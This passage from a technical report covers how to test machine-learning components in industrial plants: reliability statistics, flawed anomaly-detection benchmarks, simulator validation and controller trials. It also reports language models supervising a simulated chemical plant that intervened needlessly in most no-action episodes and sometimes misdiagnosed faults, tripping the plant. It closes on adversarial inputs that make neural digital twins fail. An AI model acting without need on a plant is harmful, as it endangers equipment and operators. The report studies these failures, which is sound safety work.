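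Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers find and remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t failure-free hours at

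t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Repairs bring diminishing returns because programmers first find the faults that show up most often. In test data from a command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold.

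A good development process adds less confidence in a system's safety than its supporters often claim. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, far below what a very strict target needs. Having several teams write separate versions also helps, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

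These arguments are decisive for SIL 3 and SIL 4 claims about continuous control, but they're much weaker for functions that act on demand. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system with few inputs is quick to test if each test is short. The runaway detector needs 2,995 tests for a SIL 3 claim, which would take 125 days at an hour each, or 50 minutes on a simulator that runs each test in a second. The simulated tests count only if their upsets are realistic enough. Butler and Finelli also caution that slow systems usually take longer per test and that someone has to judge every result.

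Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, Ashmore adds, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### Using evidence from before the tests

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes before testing, and update it with the test results. They can avoid some of the long test times, because reviews, proofs and experience with similar systems can all support the prior. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a few beliefs and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

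Suppose the assessor has a confidence θ that the runaway detector's failure probability is at most ε, and needs to show that it is below b. In the worst case, a good detector is only just as good as ε and a bad one is only just worse than b, where tests have most difficulty exposing it. After n tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

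If the assessor is already 75% confident that the probability of failure per demand is 0.001 or lower, and needs to show that it is 0.01 or lower, 204 failure-free tests give 95% confidence. This is about a third fewer than the 299 required by the earlier formula. With a starting confidence of only 50%, the number is 326, so prior evidence reduces the number of tests needed only if it is already strong.

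Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe before testing that the system meets the target. Caution can also increase the number of tests needed. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely requires 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges may need 46,861.

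More testing can reduce confidence, even when every test passes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who suspects that the test results are not independent. A run of passes raises this assessor's confidence at first. As the run grows, it becomes more plausible that the passes have another explanation, such as every test being too easy or a judge overlooking failures, and confidence eventually falls.

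The fall does not happen if the assessor has good reason to think the software may be free of faults. Salako and Zhao apply this argument to simple nuclear protection systems. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect model unlikely in any real application, so the argument is difficult to apply to neural networks. For the reactor's small network, a proof could support the belief that it has no faults, within the limits of the proof's assumptions.

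### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The formulas require tests drawn from the operating profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of test inputs be identical to this profile, not merely similar. In their example, one input switches a program into a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its safety function. If that input never occurred in the old plant but occurs occasionally in the new one, years of good records from the old plant provide no evidence about the resulting failures. For the reactor, tests drawn only from winter records would leave out warm river water. Engineers often add difficult cases to find faults, which is sensible, but the failure rate in such a set does not estimate the rate in service unless they reweight the results.

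The tests also have to be independent. A year of readings taken every second gives the reactor's team 31.5 million rows, but these are far from independent, and nearly all show normal running. For the runaway detector, one test is a whole upset. Ladkin and Littlewood accept this approach for functions that need a memory of past readings, as long as the software returns to the same initial state before each sequence. If the year contained four upsets and the detector caught them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The remaining rows help to measure false alarms but hardly affect this limit.

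A person or a program must judge every test result correctly. If the judge misses one failure in ten at random, the number of tests needed for SIL 2 rises from 299 to 332. Missing the same kind of failure every time is much worse. For example, if the same faulty simulator supplies both the test and the expected answer, no number of tests will reveal the errors they share.

Finally, the model must stay the same, because a retrained or newly converted version has no test record of its own. The operating environment matters as well. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a jammer, although its developer had assured them that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. A long operating history would not have exposed this dependence if the signal had always been available.

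### Why accuracy misleads when danger is rare

Suppose the runaway detector judges each hour of operation separately, and one hour in 10,000 contains the start of a runaway. The detector flags 90% of these hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. Over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, the expected results are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a runaway | 9 | 1 | 10 |
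| Normal hour | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

The detector is right in 99.0% of hours, but a device that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% and would miss every runaway. Recall and precision are more informative measures. Recall is the share of dangerous events that the detector catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, here nine in 1,009, or 0.9%. The plant would have a false alarm about every four days and a genuine one about every 15 months. Operators might well start to ignore such a detector, and if it stopped the feed by itself, it would interrupt production about 88 times a year without cause.

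Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the dangerous events are. Public datasets for industrial anomaly detection have much higher base rates than a real plant. Three of the most widely used are SWaT, from a water treatment testbed in Singapore, WADI, from a connected water distribution testbed, and HAI, which combines real equipment with simulated power generation. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), anomalies make up 12.1% of the test rows in SWaT, 5.8% in WADI and 4.0% in HAI. At SWaT's base rate, the runaway detector's precision would be 93% instead of 0.9%, with the same recall and false alarm rate.

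Some recent work raises the share of attacks further. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) describes a detector developed on 16,500 normal rows and 13,500 attack rows from SWaT, split so that each part kept the 45% attack share. At that base rate, even the runaway detector would have a precision of 99%. Balanced data can be useful for training, but precision calculated from them does not show how many false alarms operators would face.

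### Flawed tests of industrial anomaly detectors

Many detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, and the usual test contains the same types of attack, so it doesn't show how well they detect unfamiliar ones. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) retrained three published detectors with one category of attack left out at a time, then tested them on that category. They used 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline system, about 22% of them from 35 types of attack in seven categories.

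The recall of one detector, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), fell from 97.8% to 2.2% on attacks that send false control parameters. A neural network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3% on false commands to change the state of equipment. However, both detectors still caught almost all the attacks in one category that they had never seen. Precision changed very little, so a team that watched only precision would have missed the drop in recall.

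One kind of attack replaced pressure readings with random values. The detectors easily recognised impossible values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, even when that attack was not in their training data, but recall dropped sharply for a variant whose values stayed mostly within the normal range. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had largely memorised known attacks. Their study tested three detectors on one dataset. It did not cover detectors trained only on normal operation, which avoid this weakness but generally raise more false alarms.

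Counting rows instead of events exaggerates the evidence. SWaT's test period has 449,920 rows, of which about 54,600 are anomalous, but *PhaseNet++* (2026) reports only 36 attacks. If the anomalous rows were independent tests, a detector that caught them all could support a miss rate below 0.006%. With 36 independent tests, the same result could only support a rate below 8%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the testbed's researchers chose the attacks and a real attacker will choose different ones.

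Point adjustment, a scoring method, adds to the exaggeration. If a detector flags a single row of an attack, the method counts every row of that attack as detected. An alarm in the last second of a 20-minute attack would then get the same score as one in the first second, though it would be useless to an operator. *PhaseNet++* avoids this adjustment, but its test set contained 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows, so 21% of the windows were attacks.

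A single score can also hide large differences between kinds of event. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorted attack periods by visible effect, such as a slow drift, a sudden spike or an oscillation. The attack periods in WADI were mainly repeating patterns, those in HAI were drift and oscillation, and those in SWaT were frozen readings, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of performance on the others. On SWaT, a simple detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.44% for separating attacks from normal operation but only 37.84% for identifying the kind of behaviour. The second task is harder, and the labels came from the researchers' own rules, so the lower score does not mean that the detector missed most attacks. However, the first score gave operators little indication of whether the detector could tell a stuck sensor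 from a slamming valve.

The order of the data matters too. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites research in which the ranking of detectors changed with the score and test procedure, and other work on test sets that leak future information into training. The reactor team could avoid much of the risk of these problems by holding out complete upsets, leaving whole types of upset out of training, and reporting the number of missed events and the false alarms per month.

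### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A component can also report its uncertainty. A model's probabilities are calibrated if events that it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If runaways occur in 0.01% of the reactor's operating hours, a model that gave every hour a 0.01% chance of a runaway would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn of one.

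Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a range that contains the true value with a guaranteed minimum probability. Suppose a network estimates the hottest temperature in the vessel. The team takes 999 examples that it did not use for training and sorts the sizes of the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 1.8 °C, the team reports every later estimate as plus or minus 1.8 °C. This range contains the true temperature with a probability of at least 95%.

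If the new example comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank when all 1,000 errors are sorted from smallest to largest, so it is among the 950 smallest with a probability of at least 950/1,000. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the team uses the calibration error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. It works for any network and any distribution of errors.

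The guarantee from conformal prediction is an average over all conditions. If one hour in 10,000 contains the start of a runaway, the predicted range could be wrong in every one of those hours and still be right 95% of the time overall. A separate guarantee for upsets needs calibration examples from upsets, at least 19 for a 95% range and 999 for a 99.9% range. With only four upsets on record, the highest level the method can guarantee is 80%. The shortage of dangerous events therefore limits conformal prediction as well as ordinary testing.

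The guarantee also weakens when the plant changes, because old and new examples are no longer exchangeable. If the network's errors follow a bell curve and fouled pipes double their spread, a range designed to contain the true value 95% of the time will contain it only 67% of the time. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024) found that simple anomaly detectors performed very well on a benchmark based on an autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing, but that fluctuating environmental conditions were a significant challenge. In closed-loop control, the network's own valve settings can also contribute to changes in the plant.

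Engineers can either recalibrate on recent data or widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success. The second method can keep the long-run share of ranges that contain the true temperature near 95%, even as conditions shift, but it requires the true temperature after each estimate. It also widens the range only after a miss, which may be too late during a runaway.

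## Simulators, test rigs and plant trials

A test is good evidence of how a component will perform in a plant only if the test conditions resemble the plant's. An untested controller could damage equipment or hurt someone, so engineers usually start in simulation, which is safer but less realistic, then connect the component to the real process and give it control in small steps.

### Six stages from simulation to full control

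The table applies the usual sequence to the cooled reactor's network. The criteria are examples, and a team should set its own before each stage begins so that nobody relaxes them after seeing the results.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Example of a criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Unstable control and responses to dangerous upsets | Effects that the simulator leaves out | The vessel stays below its temperature limit in every planned upset, even with altered reaction rates |
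| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Late outputs, wrong signal scaling and faults in the converted model | Errors in the simulated plant | No missed deadline in a week at the PLC's heaviest load |
| Shadow mode | Bad sensor data, unfamiliar conditions and disagreements with the present controller | The plant's response to the network's outputs | Engineers can explain every large disagreement, including those during start-up and in warm weather |
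| Operator-approved advice | The plant's response to single settings and the operators' ability to catch bad ones | Control at full speed without a person filtering the outputs | Operators catch deliberately bad test advice, and engineers have resolved every real rejection |
| Limited control | Closed-loop behaviour over hours or days | Behaviour outside the permitted range, hours or season | No more alarms, trips or manual takeovers than under conventional control in similar conditions |
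| Full control | Seasonal effects, wear and drift | Responses to emergencies that have not yet happened | Regular reviews, with every retrained version going back to an earlier stage |

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real controller to a simulated plant. The controller receives signals in the form that real sensors would send, and the simulator calculates the effect of each output. The desalination test by Doumanidis and colleagues used this setup with a real PLC. Such a test would catch a program that reads a transmitter's full range as 200 °C when it is 250 °C. It adds no evidence about the chemical reaction, because the simulator uses the same reaction equations as in the first stage.

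In shadow mode, the network receives live plant data and calculates valve positions, but the conventional controller still operates the valves. The network is therefore tested only under the conditions that the conventional controller produces. In a simplified reactor, a temperature error e grows by 20% per cycle without correction, and a sound controller subtracts 0.7e. If the conventional controller keeps the error within 0.1 °C, the correction from a faulty network that would subtract only 0.1e differs by at most 0.06 °C, which looks trivial in the records. Once in control, the faulty network would let the error grow by 10% per cycle, and 0.1 °C would exceed 10 °C after 49 cycles. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording the network's outputs in shadow mode and simulating how the plant would have responded to them.

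Operator-approved advice suits slow processes, because an operator can consider a new valve setting every 15 minutes but not every second. At this stage, the reactor's team would have to test a slower version of the task, such as advice on the temperature set point, and would get no direct evidence about fast control of the valve.

### Checking the simulator against the plant

A simulator is a model, so it also needs validation. The basic method is to compare its output with plant records that its developers did not use to build it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) used a digital twin (a simulator of one particular installation) of a papermaking process and compared three features of its output with held-out production records.

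They first compared the distribution of each measurement, such as how often the paper's moisture took each value. This comparison ignores time, so a simulator could pass it with the right values in the wrong order. They also compared autocorrelation, which measures how closely a reading resembles earlier readings of the same quantity. Finally, they compared step responses, which show how the process reacts when an input suddenly changes. Step responses matter most for control, because a controller depends on the effects of its own actions.

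Another check is to run the plant's existing controller in the simulator and see whether it behaves as it does on the real plant. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. The researchers simulated two real discharges, or single runs of the machine. In one, the real plasma oscillated within bounds, while the simulated plasma tended to make large excursions or escape control.

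Xing and colleagues then multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added realistic sensor noise, which produced an oscillation like the real one. The other discharge needed a factor of 2.6. These corrections probably made the simulator more useful for training. But because the team chose a separate factor for each discharge, the improved match is weak evidence that the simulator would predict a new discharge. A stricter check would fix the factor first, then compare the simulator's prediction with a discharge not used for tuning.

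Plants have few records of emergencies, so a reactor simulator can match five years of steady operation and still be wrong about the first minutes of a thermal runaway, the period engineers most need to simulate. Laboratory measurements of the reaction's heat output can supply some of the missing data.

### Why a learned controller finds the simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning searches for the actions that earn the most reward in the simulator. If the simulator overestimates the reward under some conditions, the controller learns actions that lead to those conditions.

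Suppose a reactor simulator is wrong by 0.5 °C in most conditions but by 8 °C when the cooling water flows very slowly, because it doesn't model hot spots. The conventional controller uses such low flows 1% of the time, so the simulator's average error on plant records is about 0.6 °C. A network rewarded for saving water might use them 60% of the time, which would raise the average error to 5 °C. The check against plant records correctly measured the simulator's average error, but only for the mix of operating conditions under the conventional controller.

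*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows how much a simulator's errors can affect the controllers trained in it. The researchers trained controllers entirely in learned simulators, then measured their performance in the original environments, which were four standard control tasks. Controllers trained in a conventionally fitted simulator failed on three of the four, including balancing a pendulum. Those trained in a simulator fitted by a method that takes the controller's behaviour into account came close to the best possible performance on all four. The original environments were also computer models, so the experiment isolates the simulator's errors from the sensor faults and delays of real equipment.

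*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) warns that simply mixing simulated and real experience in training is bound to fail when the simulator's errors are severe, and proposes a statistical correction. In robotics, engineers commonly compare simulated and real runs and refine the simulator after each round. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), teams often settle on a single "validation" simulator whose differences from the hardware they know. Knowing these differences makes results easier to interpret, but a controller trained and tested in one simulator can exploit the same error in both stages. A second, independently written simulator would be more likely to expose the problem.

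### Approving controllers for the Tennessee Eastman process

Much research on plant control uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, based on a real one, that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which removes unwanted substances from the product. In the revised version, a controller receives 41 measurements and adjusts 12 variables. The plant is unstable without control and shuts down if, for example, the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals or its temperature reaches 175 °C. Because the simulator is public, researchers can compare controllers under identical disturbances.

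Jang and colleagues used this process and the papermaking twin to test an automatic procedure for deciding whether a trained controller is fit to deploy. Engineers first specify the conditions the controller must handle, of which 70% are normal and 30% are stressful, such as noisy sensors or sticking valves. They count a controller as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of these conditions. The procedure then runs simulations, concentrating on the parts of the border between success and failure that matter most to the decision. A neural network estimates the controller's probability of failure from the results, and conformal prediction adds a safety margin based on the network's errors for 500 other controllers.

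The procedure approves the controller if the estimate plus its margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds 5%. Otherwise, it abstains and the plant keeps its conventional control.

Averaged over both processes, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The figure for Tennessee Eastman alone was 5.1%. The procedure reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers and needed about 152 simulation runs for each, roughly half as many as most alternatives.

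These results depend heavily on actual conditions matching the specification. When they differed by 30%, wrong approvals rose to 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced them only to 9.2%. The formal guarantee is also loose, since it allows up to 10% of candidates to be both unsafe and approved. It assumes that the new controller is typical of the group used for calibration, whereas a plant team would normally submit the best of many attempts. The procedure is therefore more useful for screening out poor controllers than for giving final approval. Jang and colleagues advise combining it with checks on the digital twin and a period in shadow mode.

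### From the simulator to the tokamak

Tokamaks provide some of the clearest evidence that learned controllers can move from simulation to real equipment. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained networks in a simulator, for one to three days each, to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. They then ran the networks on the machine without further adjustment. Each network read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

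To keep the simulator's errors from spoiling the result, the team varied plasma properties that nobody can measure directly, such as electrical resistance, during training, within ranges taken from past experiments. They also added delays, sensor noise and voltage errors. When the plasma entered conditions that the simulator represents badly, they ended the simulated run and gave a large penalty, so the network learned to avoid those conditions. The power supplies were known to sometimes stick at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the team also penalized currents near zero, which taught the network to pass through that region with a higher voltage.

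Before each deployment, an automated test checked that the compiled network always finished within its 50-microsecond limit. A conventional controller then started the plasma and handed over at a set time. In the basic demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current, against a goal of 5, and 0.75 centimetres for the plasma's shape, against a goal of 2. Some quantities still settled slightly away from their targets. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) worked on this steady error in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* and confirmed the improvements seen in simulation with new experiments on TCV.

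*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of controllers outside their training conditions on another machine, a tokamak in San Diego. The controllers took over near the end of discharges so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' experiments. In the first test, a separate fast stabiliser stayed on. In the next, the researchers extended the period of control from half a second to three seconds and switched the stabiliser off partway through, with no loss of control quality.

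In that longer test, the heating was stronger than in the training reference. The network kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Controllers trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure performed better. Over 11 discharges, they usually kept the centre within 0.7 centimetres of its target, but the vertical position of one boundary point, which the simulator represented less well, was typically off by 4 centimetres. Because the errors clustered around particular values rather than zero, Subbotin and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between simulation and experiment was the main limit on precision.

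Xing and colleagues also moved from simulation to hardware, with the network's weights frozen. Their controller held the plasma's vertical position for a limited window in each of more than ten discharges, and the normal control system ran the rest. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing PID controller's, but it needed less control effort from the coils.

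These tokamak tests lasted seconds or less. Each discharge started afresh, and the teams could study its records before attempting the next. A distillation column runs for months without a restart, and a small error one day can affect the product the next, so a successful tokamak test cannot replace a long trial in a process plant.

### A distillation column in Japan

A reinforcement-learning controller has operated part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The plant uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports a 2026 conference talk by a manager at ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant.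 Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller, supported the article's production.

The team chose a task that conventional control had not solved, and left alone the loops where PID control already worked well. This choice also meant that operators could run the column by hand instead, which they already knew how to do.

Yokogawa (2022) describes the preparation, which began in August 2020. The controller learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked its decisions against live data and old operating data, including data from periods when problems had occurred. They asked experienced operators whether the proposed settings made sense. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain, the team retrained it. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

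Direct control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 35 days (840 hours). Fixed rules limited the controller's outputs, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to normal control at any time. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. This is modest statistical evidence, since 840 hours without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 280 hours.

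In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had already spent six months reviewing its advice. The run without takeovers therefore depended partly on their willingness to leave the controller alone.

ENEOS adopted the controller permanently after almost a year of further testing, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam over that period than manual control. The companies measured this saving themselves, against the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level. The comparison supports replacing manual control with this controller, but it doesn't show how much of the saving another form of automation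 would have achieved. Because the comparison is before-and-after, the measured saving may also include the effects of changes in the feed or the weather.

Yokogawa has given different accounts of whether the controller stayed the same. In its 2023 announcement, it said that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In a later customer story, it described a new and more stable version that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. These accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if engineers changed the model in April, the 840-hour trial tested the earlier version.

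According to ENEOS, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. This is much stronger evidence of durability than the original trial. It would be stronger still if the companies published how often operators had switched the controller off, when engineers had changed the model and how many unusual situations had arisen.

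### Cooling two commercial buildings

The most careful comparison with an existing controller comes from building cooling, a less hazardous application. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a controller at two sites for three months each. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building controls. Every five minutes, the controller chose set points and which equipment to run, and the building's existing safety checks could change those choices.

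The team let the learned controller and Trane's conventional rules run the cooling plant on alternate days. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the smaller saving came from a university campus and the larger one from a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

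This design is better than the before-and-after comparison at Yokkaichi because both controllers ran in the same season and used the same ageing equipment. Trane had also improved its rules before the trial, which made the baseline harder to beat. However, the developers measured the benefit themselves, and the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand because the equipment was already running near its maximum, leaving little to optimise.

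The trial also had no simulator. The team had less than a year of records, and the old rules had made nearly the same choices throughout, so a model trained on these records could predict energy use well without taking the controller's actions into account. Its average error did not reveal this fault. The engineers wrote small tests based on their knowledge of the equipment. In one, they changed the chilled-water set point by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the expected direction and by a plausible amount. A similar test would suit the reactor's network, where more cooling water should lower the predicted temperature.

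Luo and colleagues had to express the building managers' requirements as 59 limits on actions and 24 on measured conditions. The controller could always obey the limits on actions, but it had to predict whether it would break the limits on conditions. It broke those about as often as the conventional rule-based controller did, and some turned out to be too strict for either controller to meet. Occasional violations are acceptable when the aim is a comfortable building, but a team working on a hazardous reactor would have to decide for each limit whether they are acceptable.

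The system retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so the results describe a series of models rather than one fixed model. The saving grew during the trial, perhaps because the model had learned more, but Luo and colleagues mention software fixes and changing weather as other possible reasons. The results are reasonable evidence that the retraining process saves energy, but they would be poor evidence that any one version is safe, since each ran the plant for at most a day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

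### Language models supervising a simulated plant

Language models have also supervised a chemical plant, but only in simulation. Alhazmi (2026), of the chemical company SABIC, tested them on the Tennessee Eastman process in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. The models took over the part of a control-room operator's job that involves diagnosing an abnormal situation and correcting it before the plant trips.

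After an alarm, or every two hours, the language model received a summary of the plant's state, including how soon each quantity would reach its limit. It could test actions in a simulator before choosing one. It was permitted to change a set point, switch on a prepared control function, run an approved procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits and simulated its effects before applying it, so the model did not move any valves directly.

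The test had 13 scenarios. Five needed no intervention, five led to a trip under basic control, and three required a change of product grade that basic control could not follow. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise, which gave each model 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours.

| Supervision | Episodes within all safety limits | Trips | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
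| None, basic control only | 24 of 39 | 15 | – |
| Advanced control designed by experts | 39 of 39 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | $0.07 |

The models tripped the plant in three of 156 episodes, or about 2%. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort misdiagnosed an imbalance in the raw materials as a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly, then dropped that diagnosis and corrected for a loss of feed that had not happened.

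The remaining trip occurred in a scenario that needed no intervention. GLM-5.2 responded to a harmless disturbance with a series of changes that emptied a vessel. The four configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes in which the right choice was to do nothing. Only one of these interventions caused a trip, but in a real plant the others could still have reduced production or distracted the operators.

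The checking program approved every step that led to the three trips. It evaluated each action separately over a fixed period, but the problems developed over a longer series of individually acceptable actions. Its simulator also had no information about the true disturbance, and neither would an operator's. When Alhazmi removed the checks for Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, the plant still stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes. This shows that the model's success did not depend on the checks, but it is weak evidence about their value because the model had proposed only three actions that they rejected.

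A fixed table of rules, which responded to alarms using the same prepared control functions, kept the plant within its limits as well as the language models did. The best model was better at diagnosis. It named the true cause at least once in each of the 15 episodes in which the plant would otherwise have tripped, while the rule table did so in two. Diagnosis would help a maintenance team, but these episodes do not show that it made the plant safer.

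The results also depended on the summary given to the model. At first the summary listed the product targets beside the measurements but not the difference between them, and in one scenario Claude Sonnet 5 left the product 13.6 percentage points from its target in all three runs. When the summary included the difference, the model corrected the fault every time. Engineers testing such a system therefore have to test the software that prepares the summary as well as the model.

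Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable for safety-critical settings. The results show that current models can supervise a complex plant through a well-designed interface. But the 15 dangerous episodes came from only five scenarios, and engineers had already prepared a remedy for each. The test included no faulty sensors and no comparison with human operators. Alhazmi does not claim a safety integrity level and leaves the safety instrumented system in place. A sensible next step would be to run the model in shadow mode in a real control room, where engineers could count unnecessary interventions before any reached the plant.

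### What records from working plants can show

Published trials cover installations that somebody chose to study. Surveys cover more sites in much less detail. In July, Nozomi Networks (2026) published results from a Takepoint Research survey that it sponsored with BlastWave and the publication Industrial Cyber. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave both sell security products for operational technology. The announcement does not give the number of respondents.

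Only 11.9% of survey respondents had formally mapped and reviewed the AI decisions that can directly change a physical process, affect a safety system or interrupt operation. Just over a third reported controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in these controls because they had tested them. The survey covered AI for cybersecurity, such as detecting intruders, so the figures don't measure how well plants test AI that controls valves. The sponsors also benefit from concern about security. The first figure still suggests a basic gap, because a plant can't choose the right tests for AI decisions that can affect its equipment until it has identified them.

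Public incident records can omit most failures of ML components. Suppose 1,000 plants each have one serious failure of an ML component every ten years, or 100 failures a year across all plants. If operators and safety systems stop 95 of these before anyone is hurt, and one in five of the others becomes public, there is one public report a year.

Plant records can also omit the causes. If the reactor's network supplies too little cooling and the high-temperature trip stops the feed, the plant's log may record only a high temperature and a successful trip. To find the cause, an investigator would need the network's inputs, output and version at that moment. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce. Companies also have commercial reasons to announce successes and keep failures private. Few plants have let ML components control hazardous equipment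 for long.

Incident counts also need a measure of exposure, such as operating hours, because one failure in 100 hours and one in a million hours look the same in a list of incidents. Plants could make their records much more useful by logging the hours each model version spends in control, every manual takeover and every demand on the safety system, including those that end without harm.

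## Experiments with hostile inputs and corrupted data

Rigs and plant trials expose a component to upsets caused by weather, wear and ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can choose the input on which it fails. If the reactor's network makes a serious error on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, and the plant might run for years without encountering that input. An attacker who finds it can supply it at the worst moment. Failure rates from statistical testing don't cover attacks because they depend on how often each input occurs in service, which an attacker changes.

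### Why random errors are a weak test

Suppose an output adds up n readings, each with the same weight w and each wrong by an amount e. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output is typically wrong by about w·e·√n. If an attacker chooses the signs, the errors add up to w·e·n, which is about √n times as large. That factor is ten with 100 readings, but only two with the four inputs of the reactor's network.

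In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on four neural networks that replace a slow physics simulation of a heat exchanger. Each network estimates the pressure and flow throughout the exchanger from 102 values: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flow at 100 points along the wall. On ordinary test data, the networks' errors were between 1.3% and 1.5%.

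The researchers then used a search program to change a few values within physical limits, and counted an attempt as successful when the error exceeded 30%. For comparison, they changed the same number of values at random, 50 times per case.

| Network | Search, 1 value changed | Search, 3 values changed | Search, 10 values changed | Random, 1 to 10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
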